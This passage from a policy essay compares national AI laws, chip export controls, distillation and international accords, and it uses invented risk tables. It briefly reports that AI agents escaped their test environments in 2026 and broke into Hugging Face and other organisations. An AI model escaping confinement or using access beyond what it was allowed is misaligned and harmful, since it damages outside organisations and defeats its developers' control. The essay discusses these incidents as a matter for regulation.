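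*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing to let officials examine a model. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

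Suppose a developer with annual sales of €10 billion could earn an extra €500 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. The largest possible fine is €300 million, so the fine alone would not deter the company even if it expected the Commission to catch it every time. Losing the European market might deter it, because if a fifth of its sales came from Europe, withdrawing its products there could cost it up to €2 billion a year.

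The European Commission's inspection powers go well beyond anything in the international AI commitments made so far. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it. They can ask for the same access as the developer's own employees, and can make the company switch off any logs that would show what they examined. In an urgent case, if they have initial evidence of a breach, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, they must give the developer at least 21 days to answer their findings.

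The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The first serious test concerns the AI agents that hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The AI Office then sent formal requests.

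In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies formally, perhaps that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Nearly five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the Commission had neither opened a formal case nor fined anyone over it.

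A case could also fail in court. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*), and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers can argue either way about whether that includes a test in which an agent attacks a real company after its developer meant to confine it to an artificial environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes might still count as a failure to assess risks.

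If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission could ban a dangerous model from sale while its developer continued to use it internally. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, much as the Council of Europe's convention does.

Enforcement also needs people who understand the models. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The European Commission convened the panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control.

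### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

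SB 53 covers some of what the EU may have exempted. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting outside its developers' control. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework, but the company still writes the framework and can word it loosely enough to dispute an alleged violation.

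New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. By contrast, the companies that signed the White House Accord only promised to hire auditors.

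A $1 million fine is 0.01% of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion. These laws will therefore work mainly by exposing bad conduct to customers, investors and courts, unless the states raise the penalties. They also depend on the federal government tolerating them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

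### Reaching developers abroad through their customers

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A Chinese or American developer that wants European customers has to do the required risk assessment, and if it sells the same model everywhere, people outside Europe may benefit too. The EU uses access to its market in the same way with its carbon border charge.

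A company can also avoid a strict law by staying out of the market it covers. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation as its reason for not offering the EU a new model that could process images. Meta could still develop the model and sell or release it elsewhere. A developer that wants a model only for its own research, or for a government outside Europe, has even less reason to care about EU rules.

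Control over market access gives regulators the most influence over ordinary commercial AI products, and much less over systems that are developed in secret or whose owners expect to gain more from using them than from selling them.

### Chip controls and smuggling

The United States can also reach foreign developers by restricting the chips they need. In October 2022 it barred exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips. The rules also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology. They can affect Chinese developers that sell nothing in the United States.

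The first version of the US export controls left a gap that let Nvidia design a slower chip, the H800, and sell it legally to China until the United States banned those sales in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, nevertheless said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive even though export controls have left them with far less computing power. Chinese models remain some months behind the best American ones, but nobody knows how large that gap would be without the controls. The shortage of computing power may also have pushed Chinese companies to write more efficient software and build their own chips sooner.

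Smuggling weakens the controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one data centre could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling in the draft AI agreements, in about 83 days. But the smuggled chips are of several types and are spread across many places, so a single project could probably use only some of them.

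The wide range of the estimate shows how little the authorities know about the trade. Grunewald and Fist point out that the American export agency had one officer abroad to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region many smuggled chips pass through. Prosecutors do bring cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But such cases don't show what share of the trade the authorities stopped.

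The policy has also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, another chip Nvidia designed for China, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In September it extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. China announced wide new controls on rare earth minerals in October. In November each side suspended its latest measures for a year, which shows that a country strong enough to retaliate can bargain for relief from another country's law.

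Even perfect chip controls would not make Chinese AI safe, because they limit a developer's computing power but do not require the developer to test its models, protect the weights or stop dangerous research.

### Copying a rival's model

Distillation offers a way around a shortage of chips. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

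The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. An advisory warns companies and names suspects but imposes no penalty. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

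American companies can close suspicious accounts and look for unusual patterns of questions, but they would find it much harder to get a Chinese court to punish a breach of their terms. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in July defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. This disagreement matters for how far the United States could slow AI alone.

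### The supply-chain pact of November 2026

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) counts over 20 supporters in June for Pax Silica, a wider American-led partnership. Only some of those supporters signed the declaration.

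The signatories want to protect the technologies and supply chains on which AI depends, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. They will set up five working groups. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions and does not limit what members themselves may develop. At the June summit, American officials presented Pax Silica's approach to AI as favouring growth over restrictions. The partnership is therefore evidence that governments can cooperate on the supply of AI hardware, but it provides little evidence about whether they would use that cooperation to make AI safer.

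### Illustration: a harm that adds up

Some harms grow with the total amount of an activity. AI-assisted fraud is one, because each fraud that authorities prevent spares a victim even if others continue. The invented figures below show how coverage, depth and compliance combine.

| Approach | Activity covered | Cut required | Share of the cut achieved | Leakage | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
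| Weak global accord | 95% | 20% | 50% | None | 9.5% |
| Strong national rules | 60% | 70% | 90% | None | About 38% |
| Strong national rules | 60% | 70% | 90% | A quarter of the reduction | About 28% |

The first result is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.095. National rules achieve about four times as much because they require a deeper cut and more people obey them. The weak accord would do equally well only if leakage cancelled about three quarters of the national rules' benefit.

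Even if every party complied perfectly, the accord would reduce the harm by only 19%. An accord as demanding and well enforced as the national rules would reduce it by about 60%, so wide participation is valuable if states can get it without making the accord less demanding.

### Illustration: a harm that one developer can cause

In a weakest-link problem, a single actor's failure is enough to cause the harm. Releasing a model that could help almost anyone make a biological weapon might be such a failure, because nobody could recall every copy.

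Suppose five developers each have a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A weak global accord lowers each risk to 20%. National rules lower three of the risks to 3% but do not cover the other two developers, whose risks might stay at 30% or, if they race ahead, rise to 45%. The table gives the chance that no developer causes a disaster. The first column of results assumes the developers' risks are independent. The second assumes they are completely linked, as might happen if everyone used the same flawed method, so that a safer developer causes a disaster only if the riskier ones do too.

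| Approach | Independent risks | Completely linked risks |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 17% | 70% |
| Weak accord for all five | 33% | 80% |
| National rules for three, others unchanged | 45% | 70% |
| National rules for three, others race | 28% | 55% |
| Strong accord that holds all five to 3% | 86% | 97% |

These figures are also invented. With independent risks, the national rules give 0.97³ × 0.70², or about 45%. Even if the rules made the three regulated developers perfectly safe, the result would be only 49%, because the other two would still be dangerous. With completely linked risks, the riskiest developer determines the result, so national rules that do not cover it do not improve the result.

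The ranking depends on how the outsiders respond. If the risks are independent, national rules beat the weak accord as long as each outsider's risk stays below about 40%. The example also favors the weak accord by assuming that an agreement nobody enforces removes a third of every developer's risk. If the accord lowered each risk only from 30% to 27%, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 21%, lower than under national rules even with the race.

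### The case for acting at home first

A government can pass a law without waiting for a rival to sign a treaty. It can also send inspectors into a company's offices, protect employees who report wrongdoing and ask a court to impose a fine. Most of the few leading AI developers are American, so a single US law could cover much of the most dangerous work.

mtslive, in *America First*, takes this reasoning further and asks whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, since no other country can produce a model at the frontier. The need for global coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake it. If Chinese developers advance mainly by distilling American models, they would slow down when the Americans did. If distillation is only one of several reasons for their progress, they would keep advancing and eventually take the lead.

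Domestic law would also help if a treaty came later. A government that promises to limit training runs has to find out what its own companies are doing and stop those that break the limit. When Chinese factories made banned CFCs, China could end the breach because it had inspectors and criminal courts. A state without similar powers over AI companies might sign a treaty sincerely and still fail to keep it.

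China already has many of these powers. The Carnegie Endowment describes its AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models. China wrote many of these rules to control public content, so they are weak evidence that it would restrain its most dangerous research. But regulators who already register and test models could probably add new tests faster than a government starting from nothing.

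National action is weakest when the government wants the dangerous system. A ministry that funds a secret military model is unlikely to prosecute the engineers who build it, and most AI laws exempt national security. A treaty can at least give other states a right to object.

### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Opponents of strong national rules argue that a country that slows its own developers will lose its lead to a rival that does not. The rival could then set the terms for everyone and might take bigger risks. On this view, the careful country loses influence without making the world safer.

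The argument is strongest against a long halt. If China is about seven months behind, as Finke estimates, and both sides otherwise keep their current pace, a three-month American delay for safety tests would leave a lead of about four months, while a year-long halt would put China about five months ahead. The United States would lose its lead sooner if American developers kept publishing their methods during the halt or if thieves stole their models.

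Many rules would delay developers much less. A developer can report incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure its weights while it keeps training models. Better security could also preserve its lead by making theft harder. The Carnegie Endowment finds that China's detailed regulations did not dramatically slow innovation, which is evidence against the claim that any serious rule would make a country fall behind. The finding does not show that a ban on large training runs would have as little effect.

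The argument also assumes that winning is valuable enough to justify the added danger. Leaders who expect that even the winner would lose control of its system have a reason to slow down alone, though a rival that disagreed could still cause the disaster. In the weakest-link illustration, the case for national rules depends on whether the outsiders race, so supporters of unilateral restraint have to show why rival states would not race.

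### The case for a global accord first

An agreement between the main competitors, the United States and China, would remove much of that fear, because neither government would have to choose between safety and its position relative to the other. The Center for American Progress argues that controls on AI cannot keep up with its progress unless developers have more time, and that the two countries can help provide that time by working together.

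AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that lack of technology is no longer an excuse. Inspectors could work beside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand, which would make it very hard to hide an unapproved training run. Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic in their reviews, but they mainly doubt that automated checks are ready. Governments would still have to let the inspectors in, and the inspectors would not see undeclared sites.

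A first accord would probably be weaker than this. Its supporters can reply that weak agreements sometimes build the institutions and habits that stronger ones need. In a March 1985 convention on the ozone layer, governments promised research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two and a half years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. Similarly, the WTO replaced GATT's weak system for settling disputes with a stricter one.

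Other weak agreements stayed weak. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after more than fifty years. The climate convention of 1992 contained no binding national limits. Kyoto added some, but the Paris Agreement lets countries set their own targets. Ozone negotiators also had advantages that others lacked, since scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985 and chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs. The early ozone convention may have made the later deal easier, but it was hardly enough by itself.

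A modest accord on AI could define what counts as a serious incident, set up regular contact between testing institutes and give officials a staffed hotline. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that both the United States and China would gain from sharing methods for testing AI and making it safe. None of this requires much trust, and a government that later wanted binding limits would already have definitions and experts to draw on.

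Even a weak accord would help considerably if it stopped the outsiders from racing. In the illustration with independent risks, that change alone raises the chance of avoiding disaster under national rules from 28% to 45%. If the accord also lowered each outsider's risk to 20%, while national law held the risk from each of the other three to 3%, the chance would be 58%. This is higher than either approach achieves alone, so governments have a reason to negotiate while they strengthen their own laws.

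Politicians may treat a weak global accord as a substitute for national enforcement. A minister under pressure from industry can postpone a difficult law by pointing to talks abroad, and opponents of a strong national standard can cite a weaker international one. AI also develops faster than treaty institutions usually do, so an accord that takes ten years to become demanding may come too late for the decisions it was meant to influence.

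### A coalition that enforces and grows

A few states could instead adopt strong rules together and use trade to bring in others. In the coalition model, penalties for staying outside can turn a small stable group into a large one. This approach suits AI unusually well because few countries make the essential chips and machines. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could supply them only to buyers whose developers accepted common tests and inspections.

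Such a coalition would have advantages over national law alone. A developer could not escape an American rule by moving to the Netherlands, and smugglers would have to deceive several customs services that shared information. Members could also share inspections, which would help states that cannot afford many AI experts. Members would have to apply the rules to their own companies first, or outsiders would reasonably see the scheme as a way to hold back competitors.

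In the weakest-link illustration, a coalition that covers three of the five developers gives a 45% chance of avoiding disaster if the outsiders' risks stay at 30%. Covering a fourth raises the chance to 62%, and covering the fifth raises it to 86%. The last member adds the most because, until it joins, its failure can undo what the others achieve. If the outsiders race, the chances with three and four developers covered fall to 28% and 49%.

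Such a coalition would therefore need China more than any other member and find it the hardest to attract. China has its own chip industry and has shown with rare earths that it can retaliate. The coalition would probably have to combine the threat of exclusion with an offer that China valued, such as reliable access to advanced chips once inspectors had confirmed that its developers followed the common rules. American supporters of chip controls would object that this would strengthen a rival, and members would need a way to stop China from leaving the coalition and keeping the chips.

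Pax Silica already includes some of the necessary suppliers, but its members have not agreed to common safety rules that a newcomer could accept in exchange for chips. The United States has not used its own export controls to obtain safety commitments either. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, he asked for 25% of the revenue and did not ask the buyers to test their models for safety.
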